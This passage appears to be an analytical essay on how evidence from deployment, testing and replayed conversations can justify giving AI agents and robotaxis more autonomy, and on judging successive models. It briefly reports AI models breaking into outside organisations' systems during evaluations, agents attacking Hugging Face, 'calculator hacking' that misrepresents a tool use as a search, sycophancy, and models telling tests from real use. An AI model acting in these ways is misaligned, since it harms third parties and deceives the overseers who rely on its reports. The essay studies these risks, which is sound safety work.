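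Six years later, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and in 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 0.21. The company adjusted the human figures for where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people don't report.

These are Waymo's own calculations, but independent work broadly agrees. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles, which found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin the rate was higher than for human drivers, although Waymo's own figures for the city, which run to 2026 and count injuries, show a much lower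 one. The record is also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, as Quartz (2026) notes.

Waymo could collect this evidence only after it had removed the drivers, so the decision to remove them had to rest on other evidence, including the simulations. Waymo calls the data a retrospective validation and says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. The total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to support a claim about deaths, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths and the car doesn't change.

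Tesla's record is much shorter. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written partly with AI, says Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. By the 3/p rule, that would rule out rates above about one injury crash per million miles, a limit well below the human rate in the areas where Waymo operates. Tesla left out miles with a safety monitor in the car, which is right for a claim about driverless operation. But its driverless cars stay on slow, restricted routes, so the record doesn't support a claim about motorways.

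Cars described as "driverless" may also have some human supervision. According to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, remote operators had taken control of Tesla's cars before five reported collisions, and Tesla does not disclose how often they step in. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many crashes the operators prevented or how often they cause one. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only make suggestions, which the car can reject.

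The safety of removing human supervision is harder to judge for AI agents than for self-driving cars. A self-driving car does much the same job on the same streets with or without a safety driver, and researchers can compare its accident rate in either case with that of millions of human drivers. An AI agent's work changes more when people stop watching it, and most of its tasks have no comparable human accident rate.

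### Collecting evidence for greater autonomy

A developer can let the agent work unreviewed on a disposable copy of the user's files and have a person check the whole result before any changes reach the originals. The agent then makes mistakes, builds on them and sometimes recovers, as it would alone, but the user can throw the result away. When a reviewer refuses an action in ordinary use, the developer can run it in a copy and see what follows. Neither method works well when other people are involved, because a copy can't show how a customer would have answered an email. Salako and Muhammad note that such reconstructions depend on a model of the world and may not be conclusive.

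The developer can also grant autonomy one type of task at a time. Auto mode already divides actions in a similar way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code may read and search files freely, and it may edit files inside the user's project because version control (a system that stores earlier versions) lets the user inspect and undo the changes. The classifier checks most other actions. If the developer kept a separate record for each type of action, 30,000 unreviewed edits without damage would rule out a damage rate above one in 10,000 for edits. The developer would still need separate evidence for sending messages.

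Random assignment would make such records more convincing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the mode as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, who could choose whether to use it. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If Anthropic had switched it on for a random half of willing users and compared the damage in the two groups, the comparison would not have been skewed by cautious people choosing one mode and busy people the other.

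Limiting unreviewed work to reversible actions reduces the harm such an experiment could do. If only 0.8 per cent of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in the API sample, a person who approves only those would see one request per 125 actions. People might also read such requests more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions, though they may have more reasons to disagree with a plan.

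The developer still needs to check that it has labelled actions correctly. A harmless-looking series of reversible steps can have a result that nobody can undo, as when an agent copies a password into a file and later publishes the file. A reversible action also becomes permanent if the backup expires before anyone notices the mistake, so the developer has to keep old versions for longer than the slowest faults usually take to appear.

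## From one model to the next

A developer that has spent months collecting evidence about an AI system will usually replace the model inside it before long. The developer may then offer its record as a reason to trust the new model, but that record could support three different claims:

1. the developer's earlier models behaved safely;
2. the developer finds and corrects faults well;
3. the developer's next model will be safe.

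To show that its earlier models behaved safely, the developer needs to record, for each model, how much it was used, how many mishaps there were and how likely a mishap was to be detected. It can show that it corrects faults well only if some faults have occurred. For each fault, it should know when users first encountered it, who noticed it, how long the repair took and whether the fault came back.

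Poor monitoring can make a developer look safer. Suppose two developers' models each cause 20 mishaps, and one developer detects 18 while the other detects two. The second developer would appear nine times safer because it missed more mishaps.

A claim about the next model needs evidence about that model, or a good reason to think that it resembles its predecessors. Suppose a developer has launched eight models, and none has caused a disaster in billions of conversations. Those conversations count as only eight trials for predicting the ninth model, because all the conversations with one model share any flaw in its training. After eight clean launches, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of launching a dangerous model is below about 31 per cent each time. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 clean launches, or nearly 15 years at four a year.

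Even this assumes that every launch carries the same risk, which is unlikely when each model can do more than the one before. Steady improvement from model to model doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explained why extrapolating the trend in disengagements is unsuitable for safety claims about self-driving cars, and a new model can break a trend more abruptly than a software update to a car. Developers also launch only the models they consider good enough. For example, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up the chance to learn how it would have behaved in public use.

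### Replacing a system with a better one

Regulators often accept a new product on the grounds that it is no worse than an old one. The US Food and Drug Administration simplifies approval for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires changes to leave the system at least as safe as before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how strong a claim such a comparison can support. Their typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces a safety system with an improved one that does the same job.

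Let A be the old system's unknown failure rate per request, and B the new system's. The "not worse than the existing system" assumption is:

P(B ≤ A) = c

Here c is the assessor's confidence that the replacement is at least as reliable as the current model. With probability 1 − c the replacement is less reliable, and the difference could be any size.

In the simplest case, the assessor knows A exactly. The least favourable possibility is that the new system only matches the old one if it is no worse, and fails on every request if it is worse. Its expected failure rate is then:

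c × A + (1 − c) × 1

If the old system fails once in 1,000 requests and the assessor is 90 per cent confident in the replacement, the resulting failure rate is about 10 per cent, a hundred times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the replacement, so more evidence about the old system would barely lower it.

Tests of the new system reduce the figure quickly. In the example below, from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 requests, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse.

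| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Ten tests alone would rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, so the comparison with the old system adds a great deal. But no number of tests can bring the expected rate below 0.1 per cent. The assessor claimed only that the old system's rate was at most that, so in the worst case both systems fail about once in 1,000 requests. To get lower, the assessor has to justify a stronger claim about the old system, such as a 50 per cent chance that it has no faults at all, which few people would claim about a language model. With that claim, the worst-case rate after 10,000 tests would be about one in 27,000.

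Littlewood and colleagues also warn against applying existing beliefs about the old system's failure rate to the new system and updating them as it passes tests. Even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, this method can be too optimistic. In one of their examples, the old system's failure rate is uncertain but averages one in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free tests of the new system, the method gives an expected rate of about 9 failures per million requests, while the cautious calculation gives about 26.

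The shortcut spreads the assessor's doubt over many high failure rates, most of which the tests soon rule out. The cautious calculation allows for the possibility that a bad system's replacement has improved just enough to pass the tests.

#### When a longer record lowers confidence

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extended the method to claims that a new system's failure rate is below a required limit. Suppose a self-driving car company replaces its driving software. For each version, the company is 90 per cent confident that the software causes at most one fatal crash in 10 billion miles. It is also 95 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. It wants to be 95 per cent confident that the new version causes at most one fatal crash in 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate for human drivers.

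If the company ignored the old version's record, it would have to drive the new version about 76 million miles without a fatal crash. The table uses the formula from Salako and colleagues to show how counting that record changes the required mileage.

| Old version's miles without a fatal crash | Miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
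| 10 billion | 112 million |

The old version's record helps most at about 460 million miles. Beyond that, further safe driving by the old version increases the amount of testing that the new one needs. Even software that only just met the company's strict goal would probably have caused a fatal crash within 10 billion miles, so an old version that has driven that far without one begins to look almost perfect. But the company has said nothing to rule out that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is dangerous. All of its 5 per cent doubt could be about that case, and every further safe mile makes that case more likely relative to the others.

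A real company would probably explain why the new version should be good even if the old one was exceptional. AI developers with excellent records need to give the same explanation, because an exceptional predecessor is harder to match.

### New training, new capabilities and new users

The value of c depends on why the developer expects an improvement. One of the strongest reasons Salako and colleagues describe is that the developer has only added a safety check, so the new system should fail only where the old one would have. Some doubt remains because an added check occasionally causes problems itself. Anthropic's return of Fable 5 with one more classifier is close to this case.

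Repairing a known fault gives a weaker reason, because repairs can introduce new faults. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 per cent as a cautious value for c in this case, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Developers can also mistake a change for an improvement, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

A better development process produces better systems on average, but a particular new system may be an unusually poor result of it, or its predecessor an unusually good result of the old process. A newly trained model fits this case most closely. A successor can easily be worse in some respect, as OpenAI's recent models show. In simulations of internal coding work, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously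 misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. A developer needs a separate value of c for each kind of mishap, because a new model may flatter users less but delete more files.

When a new model has new capabilities, part of the old record stops being relevant, as it does when an agent gains new permissions. Stelling and colleagues note that safety cases for frontier AI typically argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. The first argument fails once a model gains the ability. Past use is more relevant to the second if the developer keeps the same safeguards, although a more capable model may strain them more. The developer has to examine the third again for each new model, because whether a model attempts harm depends on its training.

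To see which parts of its record no longer apply, a developer needs a list of the harms each new ability makes possible. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

When a new model attracts new users, both the system and its conditions of use change. Littlewood and colleagues assume that the conditions stay the same, while Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, in their theorem for changed conditions, assume that the system stays the same. A developer might be 90 per cent sure that its new model is no worse for the same users, and 90 per cent sure that the new users will cause no more failures than the old ones. It may still be only 80 per cent sure of both, because the two 10 per cent doubts add up if they don't overlap. With c at 80 per cent, the simple formula above gives a worst-case failure rate of about 20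 per cent.

Salako and colleagues think the IEC 61508 standard is too harsh in giving a slightly changed system no credit for its predecessor's good behaviour, because small changes rarely make a system drastically less reliable. But training a new language model is not a small change, so the strict rule suits language models better than it suits the systems they had in mind.

### Replaying earlier conversations

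A developer can't simply put a new model's name on an old safety case, but it can reuse what it learned from earlier users.

OpenAI's system cards already report results from Challenging Prompts, a set of tests made from real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. These tests show whether a new model handles known problems better, but not how often it will encounter them. Anthropic similarly plans to use threat intelligence from its public models to check Claude Mythos Preview's safeguards. Evidence about what attackers try may carry over to a new model better than evidence about how the old model responded.

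In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a more ambitious approach at OpenAI, the replay method that the company later used to forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. The new model answers a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, and another model labels its replies. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. After release, the same labelling model labels real replies, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast from the replay.

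The old model's reply is discarded, so its good behaviour doesn't count in the new model's favour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

According to OpenAI, the forecasts typically missed by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or about 7. Replay also correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts.

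Williams and colleagues also compared replay with the simplest use of a track record, assuming that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay's predictions were closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but they were no better overall. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know before launch which categories those will be.

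The old model's record therefore predicted common misbehaviour in a closely related model fairly well. But such a record necessarily fails as a forecast when a new model behaves differently, which is when the developer most needs a warning.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were an imperfect test of prediction. The researchers fixed them before looking at the real results, but they used a version of the method that they had updated after the model's release. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

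To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so that any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay software and not from a change in users. They concluded that the software caused most of the largest errors, and that with perfect software the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since changed the software, but only new forecasts can show whether the change worked.

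Replay has an advantage over artificial tests because models rarely recognise it as a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1 per cent of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real use and at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional evaluations.

#### What replay misses

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The most serious harms may well be rarer than that, so developers still have to rely on red-teaming and other targeted tests for these.

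The new model also writes only one reply in each conversation, after earlier replies by the old model, so a fault that builds up slowly over the new model's own replies might not appear. In preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but a labelling model that checks only the final reply may miss such faults.

The sample excludes business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that uses the API, conversations with attached files, and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also contains only requests made to an older model. If a new model can run a company's accounts, people will start asking it to, and none of those requests will be in the sample.

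Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites involved have since changed, and because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do damage. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When a separate model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as guessing. Without these aids the figure was 11.6 per cent. Realistic sessions should help the forecasts, but the agents still faced only tasks that staff had given to the previous model.

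### Testing a developer's ability to correct faults

Replay can't show how well a developer handles the faults it failed to predict. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The break-ins count against Anthropic on prevention, because evaluations are supposed to reveal dangerous behaviour without exposing outsiders to it.

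On correction, the disclosure counts partly in Anthropic's favour, because the company made the breaches public. How much it counts depends on how long each breach went unnoticed, whether Anthropic or the victim noticed first, whether the company searched its other evaluations for the same mistake, and whether anybody tested the repair. A developer provides better evidence of its monitoring when it is the first to report a breach. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

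Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many faults are still hidden, which no single disclosure can show. Ecologists count fish the same way. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 20 faults, and outside researchers find 15, of which 10 are also on the developer's list. The monitoring has caught two-thirds of the faults the researchers found. If it catches two-thirds of all faults, there are about 30 in total, and five are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easy ones.

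#### Selective disclosure

Because a developer decides which faults to publish, its published record can be misleading even if everything in it is true. Suppose it finds 20 faults and repairs half of them within a week. It publishes nine of the ten quick repairs and three of the ten slow ones. Outsiders then see 12 faults, 75 per cent of them repaired within a week, when the true figure for all 20 is 50 per cent.

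An increase in disclosures is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect more faults, better monitoring or a more open policy. If outsiders treat every disclosure as a failure, they give the developer a reason to publish less.

Outsiders can seldom check a developer's account against the original data. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about model behaviour often depends on private conversations that only the developers have. Williams and colleagues tried making forecasts by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but were still right about which of two models behaved better 64 per cent of the time. An outside auditor could use this method to detect a very misleading claim, but not one that makes a model look only slightly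 better than it is.

### What a useful record would contain

A record would be most useful if the developer started it before each launch. Salako and Muhammad point out that people often collect operational data for other purposes, so it may lack the detail a later assessment needs. The table uses invented entries to show what a developer could record for a coding agent.

| Entry | When the developer writes it | Example |
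|---|---|---|
| Prediction | before launch | 2 to 8 destroyed files per million sessions |
| Outcome | after a fixed amount of use | 3 detected per million; monitoring catches about half |
| Detection delay | whenever it finds a fault | users affected from 3 March; noticed on 9 March; repaired on 12 March |
| Unresolved faults | at every launch | agent still ignores one type of folder restriction |

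Outsiders can use the predictions to judge how well the developer understands its models without waiting for dozens of launches. If the developer gives a 90 per cent range for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about 18 of the outcomes should fall within their ranges. If only 12 do, the developer is almost certainly overconfident, because if the errors were independent, a result that bad would happen by chance about once in 2,400 launches. In practice, several predictions can fail for the same reason, which makes one bad launch weaker evidence of overconfidence. A developer that predicts common faults well may still predict rare ones poorly.

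The average detection delay can be misleadingly short, because it counts only faults that somebody has found. Suppose a developer has found nine faults, each after four days, and a tenth has gone unnoticed for a year. The recorded average is four days, but it rises to about 40 when the developer finds the tenth. Developers should therefore search old logs whenever they learn of a new kind of fault, and revise their earlier figures.

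The record should also keep its original entries. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments over time without clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable revision from a lowered standard. They also found that most companies made almost no commitment to look for previously unknown risks. For such a company, a record that listed only expected faults would look complete.

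The list of unresolved faults may be the evidence from a rollout that applies best to the next model. Successive models often share training methods, so a fault the developer has not fixed has a fair chance of returning. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was still present in GPT-5.4.
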